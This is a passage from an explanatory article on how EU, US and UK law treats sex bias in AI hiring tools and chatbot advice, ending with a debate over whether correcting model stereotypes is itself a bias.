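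Keeping a human in charge may not take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the classification depends on whether the system's output materially influences the decision, even if a recruiter formally makes it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. This criterion makes sense given how closely people followed biased recommendations in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

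The Act is less clear about care. Its *Recital 58*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes social services for dependency and old age among the services that deserve special consideration. A program that decides who is eligible for care fits that description better than one that only summarises notes, although the notes may influence the decision.

The July regulation also lets companies and users of AI process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This helps less with gender, because European data protection law classes ethnicity and health as sensitive data but not sex. The provision could help an auditor check whether a system treats Black women differently from white women. It permits such checks on systems outside the high-risk category but doesn't require them. A paired audit with invented people doesn't need this permission, because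 it uses no real person's data.

### American law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers with at least 15 workers to discriminate by sex. It covers deliberate unequal treatment as well as *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group without a sufficient business reason. Disparate impact matters for AI because an employer may not have intended to favour anyone.

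In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, in an executive order titled *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII, but they have less reason to expect the government's help. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't face a higher burden of proof. A man could rely on this ruling if an employer's model rated him lower for being male.

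Some states and cities have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its employment discrimination law to automated decisions. New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools, which reports an *impact ratio*:

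$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

An impact ratio can miss what a paired audit would find. In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 of the women and 30 of the men are qualified. If the model selects all 30 qualified men and only 30 of the qualified women, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though the model rejected ten qualified women. The ratio's one advantage is that it uses the people who really applied.

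These state and local rules face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed another executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In it, he argued that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

### Advice that nobody else sees

None of these employment rules fits the case of Emma asking a chatbot what to negotiate. If she asks for remote work and Daniel asks for equity, their employer can grant both requests without treating either differently. The chatbot's developer influenced her choice but doesn't employ her.

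The European Commission makes a similar distinction in *Employment*, a guide to the AI Act. A tool that ranks candidates for recruiters counts as high-risk, while one that helps a candidate tailor a CV does not. The Commission's reasoning is that the candidate controls the second tool and is the only person who sees its recommendations. Advice on negotiating would probably fall outside the employment category for the same reason.

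A lawyer could try to argue that the chatbot itself is a service. The Equality Act forbids businesses that serve the public to discriminate by sex in the quality of a service, and a lower salary recommendation for the same job looks like worse service. A list headed by remote work is less obviously worse than one headed by equity. Emma would also need evidence that a man would have received something different, which means running an audit. American federal law offers even less protection, because its rules on public accommodations such as hotels and restaurants don't cover sex discrimination, though some states' laws do.

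### Whether developers or users should be responsible

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls British law in this area "patchy and confused". The committee objects that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator, and responsibility placed on those best able to prevent harm. Its recommendations would require developers to carry out due diligence, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026). The deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

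American courts have begun to consider a similar shift. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, a supplier of screening software, as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling let the case continue but didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The technical evidence supports dividing responsibility between developers and employers. Only developers can compare a closed model before and after post-training, retrain it or edit its internal numbers. But Lum and colleagues found that bias in one task is a poor predictor of bias in another, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company's description of itself to the prompt can bring a gap back. Developers can't test every prompt that an employer might write, so employers have to test their own.

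People who ask for private advice get it directly from the developer's model, with no employer or council in between. Emma can't realistically collect 800 answers for each gender before a negotiation, but the developer can, and it could publish the results for pay, family and relationship advice alongside its benchmark scores.

### Whether correcting a stereotype is itself a bias

Some critics argue that a developer who corrects a model's stereotypes is imposing its own politics. That view is now US policy for government purchases. Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers, including how the model represents race or sex. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes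 and America's founders. The order applies only to federal purchases and doesn't restrict what companies offer other customers.

The critics have a point about some corrections. A model told to be fair can deny a fact, and models that write most workers in their stories as women don't reflect the actual workforce. In the realistic hiring tests, models favoured women despite instructions to ignore gender.

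But leaving a model uncorrected doesn't make it neutral, because it can learn false stereotypes from its training text and exaggerate accurate averages. Developers choose the training text and the people who grade the answers, so they shape the model's defaults whether or not they intend to. A preference for neutral wording can also leave few female characters in a story, as happened in the animal stories.

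Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a model with. Answers to factual questions should be judged on accuracy, and a developer who makes a model misstate the share of nurses who are women to make a point has made the model worse. In advice or hiring, a model should give the same answer for a man and a woman when the other facts are the same. This standard doesn't require any view on how many engineers should be women, and it rules out a gap in favour of either sex.

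Fiction has no such standard. A developer could use labour statistics to decide how many nurses in stories should be female, but there is no equivalent for bears in bedtime stories. The developer could match the real population, represent the sexes equally or keep the pattern in the training text, and parents could reasonably object to any of these. It can at least disclose its choice and let users ask for something else.
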